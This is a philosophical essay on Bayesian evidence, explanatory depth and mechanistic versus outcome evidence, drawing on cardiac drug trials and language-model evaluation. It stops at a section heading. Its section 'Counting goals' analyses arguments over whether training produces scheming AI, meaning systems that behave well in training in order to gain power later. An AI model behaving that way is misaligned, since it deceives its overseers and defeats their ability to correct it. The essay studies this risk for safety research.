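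For an evaluator of AI systems, how to find the probabilities may well be the more pressing question. Roche and Sober's argument is strongest when the relevant frequencies are already known. An evaluator worried about untested inputs does not have those frequencies, and may have no better way to estimate a likelihood than to think through how a proposed mechanism would work. The estimate is only as reliable as that reasoning, and frequencies observed later can correct it.

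## Whether a deeper mechanism deserves more credence

Thinking through a proposed mechanism usually produces a story with more steps, and each added step is another claim that might be false. Yet people tend to find the longer story more convincing than a bare prediction.

### The cost of each step

Suppose a colleague predicts that a network's errors on unfamiliar inputs will reach its users, and gives five steps. The network relies on a shortcut, the shortcut needs a certain feature, unfamiliar inputs will lack that feature, nothing else in the network will compensate, and no filter will catch the wrong answers. Say each step has a probability of 90% if the earlier ones hold. The probability of the whole chain is

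0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. A sixth step at 90% would bring it down to 53%. A step that is certain costs nothing, but no step can raise the total, because the longer chain can be true only if the shorter one is.

People often mistakenly judge a claim more likely when it includes more detail. In a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, many participants read a description of a woman called Linda and judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, suggest that such mistakes can come from overvaluing how a detail ties facts together. Calling Linda a feminist connects her political and social activities, but she cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

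The 59% applies to this particular chain. If there is a 30% chance that errors will reach users in some other way when the chain breaks, the probability that they will do so is

0.59 + 0.41 × 0.30 = 0.71

The length of a story does not show that its ending is improbable, and hearing the story can reasonably raise someone's credence in the ending. A listener who gave the ending a 20% chance because they could not see how it would happen may have overlooked this route. The whole story is still less probable than its ending alone, but both are more probable than the listener had thought.

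### How detail can pay for itself

Detail can recover its cost when evidence arrives. Suppose an evaluator notices an odd pattern in a network's errors. A detailed account of the network's mechanism has a prior of 0.1, and the pattern has a probability of 0.8 if that account is true. The rival hypothesis is that something else is going on. It has a prior of 0.9 but gives the pattern a probability of only 0.05. The posterior of the detailed account is

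(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

or 64%. The likelihood ratio is 16, which outweighs prior odds of 9 to 1 against. With any ratio below 9 the vague rival would have stayed ahead. The two hypotheses must exclude each other for this to work, as these do.

The evaluator must also not have chosen the account's details to fit the pattern of errors after seeing it. Suppose the account comes in ten equally probable versions, each of which allows only its own pattern, and the evaluator picks the version that matches the observed errors. That version had a prior of 0.01, so its posterior probability is about 15%.

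Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the same arithmetic to interpret the values by which people judge explanations. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, they can write Bayes' theorem as a sum:

log posterior = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + contextual priors

apart from a constant that is the same for every rival. Descriptiveness measures how well the hypothesis predicts each fact separately, and co-explanation how much better it predicts the facts together. Theoretical values, such as simplicity, don't depend on the data. Contextual priors come from background knowledge.

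For example, suppose two odd behaviours each appear in half of comparable networks. Both will appear together in 25% of networks if they have separate causes, and in 45% if a single mechanism produces them. Seeing both in one network therefore favours the single mechanism by a ratio of 1.8. This ratio comes entirely from co-explanation, because each behaviour on its own is equally probable under either hypothesis. If the single mechanism needs an extra assumption that halves its prior odds, the net factor is 0.9, so the evidence does not quite offset that assumption.

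Two of the theoretical values come close to what people mean by depth. Power is the descriptiveness we would expect of a hypothesis if it were true, and unification is the co-explanation we would expect of it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think that either can be a virtue or a vice. A hypothesis with definite predictions is easier to test, but the world may be less predictable than the hypothesis implies. On their account, then, depth of this kind gives no general reason to believe a hypothesis until its predictions come true. They add that people may favour, as a class, explanations that reveal a causal mechanism. That preference is justified only to the extent that similar explanations have succeeded in the past.

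Conspiracy theories show the effect of neglecting the other terms. They often do well on descriptiveness, co-explanation and unification, because they account for stray facts and link everything to a few hidden meetings. But they need more and more assumptions to explain the contrary evidence, and believers fail to count this added complexity against the theory. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that some conspiracies are real, so the mistake is in how believers weigh the terms.

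### Range, robustness and promise

An explanation can also become deeper without gaining any intermediate steps. For Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation is deeper if it continues to hold under a wider range of changes to the system it explains. They imagine one neural circuit that occurs in animals from snails to humans and another that occurs in a single species of snail. A description of the first covers more animals, but it is no deeper if both descriptions hold under the same interventions. Similarly, finding the same circuit in a hundred AI models would show that the circuit is common, but not that an explanation based on it still holds when one model's inputs change.

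An explanation in terms of smaller parts is not always deeper. Weslake (2010) argues in *Explanatory Depth* that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it. A description of the rule a network follows might therefore be deeper than a list of its weights.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account covers only explanations that are already roughly true, so depth in their sense is a reason to prefer an explanation once one believes it. Widening the range claimed for an explanation cannot make it more probable.

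The preference has a practical basis. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a listener choosing which variable to alter to change an outcome. The listener's score is the number of background conditions in which altering that variable would work, so a cause that operates under many conditions is more useful to know about. Forecasters benefit because they can predict beyond the available data. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that a curve fitted to data justifies predictions only within the range of those data, while a genuine invariant supports predictions about conditions nobody has measured. The forecaster still has to find out whether a proposed invariant is genuine.

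Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, argues that we should judge truth by invariance instead of likelihood. For example, a language model trained to add three-digit binary numbers may make no errors on those and still fail on four-digit numbers. The likelihood he criticises is the probability of a statement under a model's training data. The likelihood in Bayes' theorem is a different quantity, and it fits well with testing for invariance. Suppose a network should succeed in a new environment with probability 0.9 if it has learned the general rule and 0.5 if it has learned a shortcut. If the results are independent under each hypothesis, success in three such environments gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.8 in favour of the general rule. Observed invariance is therefore a reason to believe a hypothesis, but we shouldn't give a hypothesis more credence merely because it says that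 a mechanism is invariant.

Azhar and Loeb (2020), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, propose a measure of a different kind of robustness. They ask how far a model's parameters, the numbers the model leaves open, can vary before the outcome changes noticeably. If the outcome stays about the same across a share s of a parameter's allowed range, that parameter contributes a factor of 1 + log10(1/s), and the depth of the explanation is 1 divided by the product of these factors. The first three columns below apply their formula to invented cases. The last column gives the chance that parameters set independently and at random would produce the outcome.

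| Explanation | Share of the range that works | Depth | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter, loosely set | 1/10 | 0.50 | 10% |
| One parameter, finely set | 1/1,000 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Two parameters, loosely set | 1/10 each | 0.25 | 1% |

If random settings fairly describe our ignorance, the last column gives the likelihood of each model, which directly affects how much we should believe it. Fine-tuning then counts against a model because the model made the observation improbable. The depth score can't replace the likelihood, because the last two explanations are equally deep but their likelihoods differ by a factor of ten.

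Azhar and Loeb drew random samples from a known probability distribution and measured the depth of a model of the correct form. In one series, its depth fell from 0.58 with 100 samples to 0.22 with 10 million, because a larger sample leaves less room for the parameter to vary. This fall is no reason to find the model less credible, since it continued to fit more precise data. The model was still deeper than a rival with an extra parameter wherever they could compare the two. Azhar and Loeb recommend favouring less finely tuned models when the underlying theory is unknown, but concede there is "no guarantee" that this is right.

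Their measure gives a higher score to an outcome that stays the same when the parameters change, while Hitchcock and Woodward are concerned with whether the explanatory relationship holds. A stable outcome helps a forecaster who believes in a mechanism but does not know its exact parameters. The forecaster can infer the behaviour from the mechanism more reliably, although the mechanism itself is no more probable.

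Depth can also be a reason to work on a hypothesis, even if one doesn't yet believe it. Wolf and Duerr (2023) defend this view in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* using cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first fraction of a second. The older Big Bang model could fit the observed flatness of space only with very special starting conditions, while inflation would produce a nearly flat universe from a wide range of starting conditions. Cosmologists adopted inflation as a research framework within a few years of its proposal in the early 1980s, although supporting observations took roughly another twenty years. Wolf and Duerr think its depth helped to justify that research, and they treat whether the theory is true as a separate question. They also doubt arguments that call the older model's starting conditions "unlikely", because nobody has a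 well-founded probability distribution over ways for a universe to begin. The same difficulty arises with any random setting of parameters, including those in the table.

### Detailed models of untested AI systems

People who argue about future AI systems often have to give a probability before any decisive test is possible, and many of them ask for a "gears-level" model. This is a causal model whose parts constrain one another like interlocking gears, so someone who knows how some parts behave can work out how a hidden part behaves. Because such a model describes the inside of a system, an inspection could refute it even if it had predicted all the outward behaviour correctly.

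One argument for mechanistic models is that nobody can estimate a likelihood without them. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* compares the problem to a murder mystery. A detective who can't imagine how anyone committed the murder can't judge how probable a clue would be if a given suspect were guilty, which is why the weapon and the time of death matter so much. According to the essay, people should understand a hypothesis well enough to reason as if they lived in a world where it was true. This is easy when the hypothesis is that a coin is biased, but very hard when it is someone else's theory of how AI will develop.

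Some AI safety researchers defend using models that are probably wrong. Almost any specific account of how a network works is less probable than "it works in some other way", which covers every alternative and so predicts very little. A specific model may be wrong in its details and still predict well if it is roughly right. A prediction shared by several independent models deserves more trust than one that depends on a single model.

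This is a good argument for building specific models, but it does not justify believing any of them. It works best where the outcome is already constrained. For example, many different mechanisms would lead a network to do well on the task it was trained for, so getting the mechanism wrong may not matter. On more open questions, such as what an AI system would do with far more power than it had in training, plausible mechanisms imply very different behaviour. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share an assumption or if the same few people built them all.

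The alternative is to average over many models. Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 30% in a favourite model that predicts failure with probability 90%, and 35% in each of two others that put it at 20% and 10%. The average is

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.375

or 37.5%. Someone who reasoned only from the favourite would say 90%, although they thought that model more likely false than true. Averaging needs specific models too, because "something else" has to come with a probability of failure before it can enter the sum. Those models need not be very detailed, however. As Lopez-Paz notes, most cyclists cannot draw an accurate bicycle but can predict how one will behave at different speeds and in different weather. Cyclists have had a lot of practice with bicycles, of course, and nobody has any with an untested AI system.

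The average also depends on the weights, and a critic of AI risk estimates argued in 2026 that present evidence cannot determine them. Suppose one account implies a 60% chance of catastrophe from advanced AI and another implies 2%, but both fit everything observed so far equally well, so their likelihood ratio is 1. A person who began with 80% credence in the first account will estimate the risk at 48%, and a person who began with 20% will estimate it at 14%. More such data will never bring their estimates closer. By contrast, observations of other bodies test the mechanics that would produce an asteroid impact, even if no one has seen one. The critic added that a single AI result can even push people further apart. If a new model finds many security flaws in software, one person may see a danger and another may see a better way to fix them.

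The conclusion follows if the accounts fit the evidence equally well, but that is a strong assumption, most plausible when the accounts are vague enough to fit almost anything. More detailed accounts would probably make different predictions about something before the catastrophe. Even a likelihood ratio of 1.1 per observation grows to about 17 over 30 observations, provided the observations are independent given each hypothesis. That condition often fails in arguments about AI. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives the example of a theory under which GPT-4, an AI language model released in 2023, was unlikely. The theory should lose credence for that, but it should not lose the same credence again each time someone publishes another way to steer such models, if the later successes were to be expected after the first.

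The critic proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an early sign and on which way it should shift their views. Since gears-level models describe a network's internals, the sign could be something found there. This would help only if the finding were more likely under one model than another and researchers could detect it reliably.

### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains an argument from a claim about internals to a probability about behaviour. He defines a schemer as an AI system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and he supposes that an advanced system would have goals. To do well in training without scheming, a system needs fairly specific goals, such as completing the tasks that its trainers reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because power would help it achieve most such goals and doing well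 in training would help it gain power. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith himself relies on a looser version. He argues that training seems to have many ways to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained with methods like those of the time. Good behaviour in training should barely change this estimate, because a schemer would behave well there too. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior, which comes largely from an assumption about goals inside the system.

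Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parallel argument. A network that generalises has to give the right answers on inputs it has never seen, while one that only fits its training data can give any answers on them. There are many more possible networks of the second kind, so we should expect training to produce networks that fail on new data. But trained networks often generalise well, so this reasoning must be flawed.

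Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal probability to each possibility on a list. The probability of scheming then depends on how one writes the list. It is 99% if the list has one non-scheming goal and 99 scheming ones, but 50% if the only entries are "schemer" and "not a schemer". They also deny that a network must contain a goal as a separate component. In their view, people talk of goals to summarise behaviour, so there may be nothing inside the network to count.

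A defender of counting can reply that the parallel argument should count settings of a network's weights. Many settings produce the same outputs, and simple patterns of output seem to correspond to far more settings than complicated ones do. Counting settings could therefore lead us to expect the generalisation we observe. But the counting argument for scheming would then need an estimate of how many settings produce schemers and how likely training is to reach them, which a list of possible goals does not provide. Carlsmith discusses considerations on both sides. For instance, a schemer's goal might be simpler to encode, but a schemer would have to use some of its computation to work out how to appear aligned.

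The reply therefore seems to defeat the simple version of the argument, and to leave the looser version with much less support than one might expect from the many possible goals. Belrose and Pope go further and suggest a credence of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will arise spontaneously. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% would take a likelihood ratio of 333 against scheming. Showing that an argument is bad removes a reason for a high prior, but it is not strong enough evidence to justify such a low one. The lower figure needs support from claims about what training favours and whether networks have separate goals at all. Research on trained networks could test those claims, but finding a stored goal in one network would not establish how often training produces goals that lead to scheming.

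## What medicine learned about evidence of mechanisms

Doctors have long judged treatments both by how they should work in the body and by tallying what happened to the patients who took them. In the early 1990s the founders of evidence-based medicine, a movement to base treatment on clinical research, told doctors to rely less on mechanisms and more on patient outcomes. They preferred randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Their critics think they went too far, and the two sides mostly disagree about how much weight to give a known mechanism.

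### Correlation and mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that scientists need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism to establish a causal claim. Williamson and others have since developed this Russo-Williamson thesis into a theory called Evidential Pluralism. A University of Kent summary qualifies the requirement with the word "normally", which allows exceptions.

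Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* that a correlation between A and B may arise because A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both, or it may be due to bias or chance. They add that if A does cause B, it must do so through some mechanism, and all the mechanisms linking the two must together account for the size of the correlation.

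Evidence of mechanisms and evidence of correlation also make up for each other's main weakness, as Illari explains in *Who's afraid of mechanisms?* A mechanism linking A to B helps rule out a common cause, such as the gene Fisher suggested might explain both smoking and lung cancer. A correlation helps rule out unknown mechanisms that mask the effect by working against the known one.

An invented example shows this in numbers. Suppose three hypotheses about a treatment are equally probable at first: it helps patients overall, a common cause makes it look helpful, or it has a helpful mechanism that another mechanism cancels. A correlation between treatment and recovery has probability 0.9 on the first two and 0.1 on the third. A laboratory finding of the helpful mechanism has probability 0.8 on the first and third and 0.2 on the second. If the two results are independent given each hypothesis,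 the posteriors are:

| Hypothesis | After the correlation only | After the laboratory finding only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment helps overall | 47% | 44% | 73% |
| A common cause makes it look helpful | 47% | 11% | 18% |
| Another mechanism cancels the benefit | 5% | 44% | 8% |

This arithmetic does not require two kinds of study, however. A good randomised trial on its own makes a common cause unlikely. If its positive result had probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.05 under each of the others, the trial alone would raise the probability of the first to 90%.

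Defenders of the thesis can accept this by using a distinction from Illari's *Mechanistic evidence* (2011). "Mechanistic evidence" may mean a type of evidence, such as a laboratory experiment, or it may mean any evidence about a mechanism. A randomised trial is not a laboratory experiment, but it can still be evidence that some mechanism connects a drug to recovery. Illari concludes that two weaker versions of the thesis are worth supporting and the stronger ones are not.

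Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, objects to the demand for mechanisms, at least in the social sciences. If every causal claim needs an intermediate cause, then the claim that A causes the intermediate needs another, and so on without end. Researchers also learn about mechanisms by intervening and observing the results, which is again evidence of correlation. And we can know that turning the key started the car without knowing what happened in between. These objections are strong against the demand to identify the intermediate steps, but much weaker against the claim that some mechanism must exist. However, a good trial already provides most of what that claim requires.

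The thesis is about when scientists may treat a causal claim as established, and a Bayesian estimate has no point at which a claim becomes established. But Jones and colleagues say that establishing a treatment's effectiveness requires high confidence both that it works and that further research will not greatly reduce that confidence. The second condition resembles the resilience that McCain and Poston attributed to explanations.

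### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Critics of mechanistic reasoning often cite a trial of heart drugs that began in the United States in 1987, when more than 400,000 Americans died suddenly of coronary heart disease each year. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the official registry entry, 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that the cause was an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

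Many heart attack survivors have premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's main pumping chambers. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recounts that in earlier studies, patients with frequent premature beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed premature beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent sudden deaths. Regulators had approved both drugs for certain arrhythmias, and by April 1989 their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

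There were already reasons for doubt. Beta-blockers had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they affect the body in many ways besides steadying the heart's rhythm. None of the trials of other antiarrhythmic drugs had shown a significant benefit, though most were small and had not selected patients with frequent premature beats. A pilot study of 500 patients showed that a larger trial was feasible, but it was too small to show any effect on deaths.

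In the full trial, the investigators first gave patients encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to see whether it suppressed their premature beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), it did so in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to receive the drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already shown the effect that was supposed to save lives. The encainide and flecainide part of the trial had 1,455 of these patients, and the moricizine part had 272.

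After an average of ten months, patients on encainide or flecainide had died at about two and a half times the rate of those on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the design to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who had had a heart attack in the previous 4 to 90 days and whose hearts pumped more weakly. They stopped testing moricizine too in 1991, because there were extra deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. The table adds the later totals from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), the flecainide figures from the drug's US warning label on DrugCentral, and the long-term moricizine figures from the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression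 Trial II* (2010).

| Drug | What the investigators counted | On the drug | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide, first report | All deaths | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Encainide or flecainide, first report | Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Encainide or flecainide, final report | All deaths | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
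| Flecainide alone | Deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 16 of 315 (5.1%) | 7 of 309 (2.3%) |
| Moricizine, first 14 days | Deaths and cardiac arrests | 17 of 665 (2.6%) | 3 of 660 (0.5%) |
| Moricizine, long term | Deaths and cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia | 49 | 42 |

Chance could easily explain the long-term difference for moricizine, but not the results for the other two drugs, which surprised the trial's safety board.

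The investigators did not know why the drugs had killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*, report one proposal, which involves re-entry. In re-entry, an electrical wave travels round a loop of heart tissue and keeps re-exciting it. This can happen only if the tissue has recovered by the time the wave returns, which means that

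speed of the wave × recovery time < length of the loop

In round, illustrative figures, a wave travelling at 50 cm per second through tissue that needs a quarter of a second to recover covers 12.5 cm in that time. In a 10 cm loop, it would return to tissue that has not yet recovered and die out. Encainide and flecainide slow the wave by blocking the channels that carry sodium into heart cells. At 30 cm per second, the wave covers only 7.5 cm before the tissue recovers, so it can keep circling. If this proposal is right, the drugs suppressed the premature beats but also made a lethal rhythm easier to sustain.

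The formula suggests that drugs which lengthen the recovery time should be safer. Lane and Tinker describe a trial of one such drug, d-sotalol, in patients with weak hearts after a heart attack. The investigators also stopped this trial early, because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. A longer recovery can itself set off premature beats and a dangerous arrhythmia. Researchers had again expected the wrong result because of a plausible mechanism, this time one that works in almost the opposite way to the first.

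The laboratory and clinical findings about premature beats were correct. The error was to infer from "patients with more premature beats die more often" that "fewer premature beats will mean fewer deaths". The first claim was a correlation, and a damaged heart could produce both the beats and the deaths. A patient's premature beats were about as likely to disappear whether suppressing them would prevent deaths, cause deaths or make no difference. Seeing them disappear therefore gave a likelihood ratio of about 1 between those hypotheses and could not show which was true.

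An evaluator of an AI system could make the same mistake. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that often precedes harmful answers, and they suppress it. This would not show that the harmful answers will stop, so the researchers would have to count how many the system still gives.

### A mechanism that led to the right treatment

Mechanistic reasoning had better results with another treatment for the same patients, the implanted defibrillator. The device detects a lethal rhythm in people at risk of sudden death and shocks the heart to end it. The reasoning behind it is as mechanistic as the reasoning behind the drugs. If the abnormal rhythm kills the patient, ending it quickly should keep the patient alive. Maloney reports that no other treatment for lethal arrhythmias had reduced deaths so dramatically. Reports from emergency crews who used defibrillators outside hospital were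 also favourable.

Both treatments had a plausible mechanism, but the argument for the defibrillator has fewer uncertain steps. The device acts on the event that kills the patient, while the drugs acted on a sign that such an event was more likely. The device also delivers a shock only once the lethal rhythm has begun, whereas the drugs altered the heart's electrical activity continuously, so they had more opportunity to do harm. Even so, researchers had to count deaths to confirm that the reasoning about defibrillators was right.

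### New populations and reference classes

A trial directly supports a conclusion only about patients like those who took part, and knowledge of mechanisms can help a doctor decide which other patients are similar in the relevant ways. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the main difficulty with this use of mechanisms the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new population, we have to study that population, but if we knew enough about it, we would not need to extrapolate. We can avoid this circle by comparing only the steps of the mechanism where the two populations are likely to differ. This requires less than a full study of the new population, but it depends on having found the right steps.

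Doctors have faced this problem with flecainide ever since the arrhythmia trial. The investigators wrote that they did not know whether their results applied to other patients, but guidelines came to advise against the drug for almost any structural heart disease, including thickened heart walls. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises this as an extrapolation without direct data. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the heart muscle, and adds that only 19% of the patients had had angioplasty and 19% bypass surgery, which restore that supply. If this is right, a patient with neither scarring nor poor blood supply might face little of the extra risk.

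Some evidence comes from a group without the damage. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 patients who took flecainide for arrhythmias that begin above the main pumping chambers with 154 patients from a clinic at Duke. Survival over six years did not differ significantly. The review concludes that the increase in deaths seen in the trial does not apply to such patients. But a small comparison without random assignment could miss a moderate increase in risk. Using a mechanism to declare a group of patients safe also relies on the kind of reasoning that failed in 1989.

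Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson have argued that evidence of mechanisms can help us choose a reference class, the group whose observed frequency we use to set a credence about one member. A patient with a thickened heart wall and no previous heart attack belongs to several such groups, and the rate of harm may differ between them. Roche and Sober's thesis that explanation adds nothing once a frequency is known applies only after someone has chosen the reference class.

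If the mechanism is uncertain, the doctor can weight the classes instead of choosing one. In the first report, encainide and flecainide added 4.7 percentage points to the death rate over ten months. Suppose a doctor is 30% confident that the harmful mechanism also operates in this patient to the same degree, and otherwise expects no added risk. The expected increase is

0.30 × 4.7 + 0.70 × 0 = 1.4

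or 1.4 percentage points. A finding that the harm requires scar tissue would lower the 30%, and a finding that thickened muscle also slows the electrical wave would raise it. An evaluator who knows an AI system's failure rate on one kind of input, and has to estimate it on another, could use internal evidence in the same way. Whether such estimates come true is a matter for experiment.

### Grading mechanistic studies

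If mechanisms are to affect probabilities in this way, we have to judge how good the evidence for them is. Illari warns against counting a story about a mechanism as evidence when it is only a hypothesis, and against demanding complete knowledge of the mechanism, which scientists rarely or never have.

*Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018) proposes a procedure for judging partial knowledge of a mechanism. Reviewers start with a specific hypothesis about the mechanism and examine each study that bears on one of its features. They judge whether the study's methods could detect that feature, then how well the researchers carried them out, and then whether the results are stable. Finally, they combine these judgements into a grade for the general claim that a suitable mechanism exists.

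Jones and colleagues describe a trial run of this general approach on laws that required people to wear face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The reviewers, Alexandra Trofimov and Jon Williamson, divided the hypothesis that these laws reduce infections into two steps. One study found three times as much mask-wearing where a local requirement applied, but the studies covered too few countries, so the reviewers judged the step from the law to more mask-wearing provisionally established. They judged the step from mask-wearing to fewer infections established. Because they held that a mechanism is only as well established as its weakest part, they rated the whole hypothesis provisionally established. This rule can overstate how well established a mechanism is, because a chain of uncertain steps is less probable than its weakest step.

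The reviewers then upgraded the general claim that some mechanism exists to "established", because the correlation between mask laws and lower infection rates was so robust. They also held that the evidence of mechanisms had strengthened the correlation claim. Both inferences can be legitimate, since each kind of evidence can bear on both claims. But anyone who turns the result into a probability must count each study only once.

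The International Agency for Research on Cancer uses a stricter scheme to classify substances and other exposures. Separate groups of experts grade the studies of people, the studies of animals and the mechanistic studies, and the agency uses a fixed table to convert the grades into a classification. Sufficient evidence in people puts an exposure in the highest group, "carcinogenic to humans", even without strong evidence from the other two. If the evidence in people is limited, the exposure can still reach that group if there is sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. The agency decides how much mechanistic evidence can count before it reviews a particular exposure, so reviewers have less freedom to adjust the weight to suit a conclusion.

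### The worry about motivated reasoning

Someone who wants a treatment to work can nearly always find a mechanism by which it might. Miriam Solomon, whom Jones and colleagues quote, points out that accounts of mechanisms are usually incomplete but seem complete. Jeremy Howick lists harmful practices that such accounts supported, including bloodletting and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. He also thinks that giving mechanisms more weight would help drug companies, which often want approval based on an intermediate effect such as fewer premature heartbeats. More recently, US regulators approved aducanumab largely on mechanistic evidence, and the drug was later abandoned. Other critics add that a simple rule, such as requiring two positive randomised trials, is harder to manipulate than a judgement about many kinds of study.

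Jones and colleagues, who include Williamson, reply that ranking mechanistic studies below randomised trials is a category error, because a mechanistic study investigates how a cause works and may itself be a randomised trial. Reviewers can check each study for bias according to its design, and develop new checklists for designs that have none, such as computer simulations of how people behave. Requiring reviewers to consider all relevant studies makes it harder for them to pick only the convenient ones. Jones and colleagues direct the charge of cherry-picking at orthodox reviews of face masks, which they think reached a misleading conclusion by concentrating on randomised trials.

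They also argue that different kinds of study tend to have different biases. Suppose that, for an ineffective drug, a trial and a laboratory study each have a 20% chance of a misleading positive result. If the errors are independent, both will mislead 4% of the time. If the same company designed both studies to support its drug, the chance that both mislead could be close to 20%. Jones and colleagues suggest that mechanistic studies may be less exposed to this problem because industry funds fewer of them, but that could change if regulators gave such studies more weight.

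Howick seems wrong to claim that Evidential Pluralism would have supported approving the antiarrhythmic drugs based on an intermediate effect. The theory requires a correlation between the treatment and the outcome that matters, here survival, and nobody had shown one for these drugs. His worry about how companies would use the theory is harder to dismiss, because a regulator under pressure might accept evidence of the mechanism and leave survival to be tested later.

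Jones and colleagues describe sensible safeguards, but they acknowledge that their approach has not yet been shown, across a range of cases, to reach more reliable conclusions than orthodox reviews. The review of face masks cannot show this, because experts still disagree about the right answer. A better test would be to have reviewers grade treatments by both methods before the results of large trials are known, and then compare the grades with those results.

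## Arguments for weighing internals or behaviour more in language models

The founders of evidence-based medicine ranked evidence about patient outcomes above evidence about mechanisms. Some philosophers favour roughly the opposite ranking for questions about how a language model does a task, because they think a model's answers reveal less about the process behind them than a person's answers would. Others reply that researchers cannot interpret what they find inside a model without studying how it behaves.

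### Why a model's answers may reveal less than a person's

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* considers hypotheses about a system's algorithm, meaning the representations and computations it uses to do a task. For people, decades of psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology rule out most algorithms in advance. Psychologists also know the main auxiliary factors, which are influences on performance other than the ability being tested, such as attention, motivation and working memory limits. For language models, we have only weak priors about algorithms and a poor grasp of the auxiliary factors, which include prompt format, how the software splits text into pieces and the contents of the training data. Many algorithms therefore fit the same answers, so internal evidence gains weight relative to behavioural evidence.

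An invented example shows how much auxiliary factors could matter. Suppose a subject with some ability passes a test 95% of the time if nothing interferes and 20% of the time if something does. A subject without the ability passes 10% of the time, or 90% if a shortcut is available, such as a memorised answer. For a person, the examiner puts the chance of interference at 5% and can rule out shortcuts. For a model, the examiner puts each at 50%. Averaging over these possibilities gives:

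| Subject | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure, against the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.91 | 0.10 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Model | 0.575 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.18 |

An internal finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be equally strong evidence in both cases, but it would add little to the evidence from the person's pass, while it would be stronger evidence than the model's pass.

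The premise about auxiliary factors has good support. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe several factors that can hide a model's competence. For example, models often seem better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to a correct and an incorrect sentence than when they ask the models which sentence is better. Some models fail a problem when they have to answer immediately but solve it when they can write out their reasoning first.

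But behavioural experiments uncovered both effects, so our ignorance of such auxiliary factors may be temporary. Researchers can often correct for these factors once they know about them. For example, language models once seemed worse than people at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

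The premise about weak priors is true but affects both kinds of evidence. The prior matters because "the model lacks the ability" covers many possible algorithms, and the likelihood of a pass is an average over all of them, weighted by the prior. It would not change the likelihood ratio between two fully specified algorithms. The likelihood of an internal finding is an average over the same algorithms, and to estimate it we need to know how a network might implement each one. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's method as a trick because people do the task differently. Someone who finds an unfamiliar process inside a network could easily make this mistake.

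Even a correct account of a network's algorithm can be a poor guide to its current behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf cite networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. During training, a network formed a general method while answers it had memorised earlier still interfered, until further training removed them. In that period, someone studying the network's internals would have been right that it contained the method, but its test scores would have been a better basis for forecasting its answers. The argument from priors and auxiliary factors is about abilities, so it does not automatically justify giving internal evidence more weight in a forecast.

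### If behaviour counted for nothing

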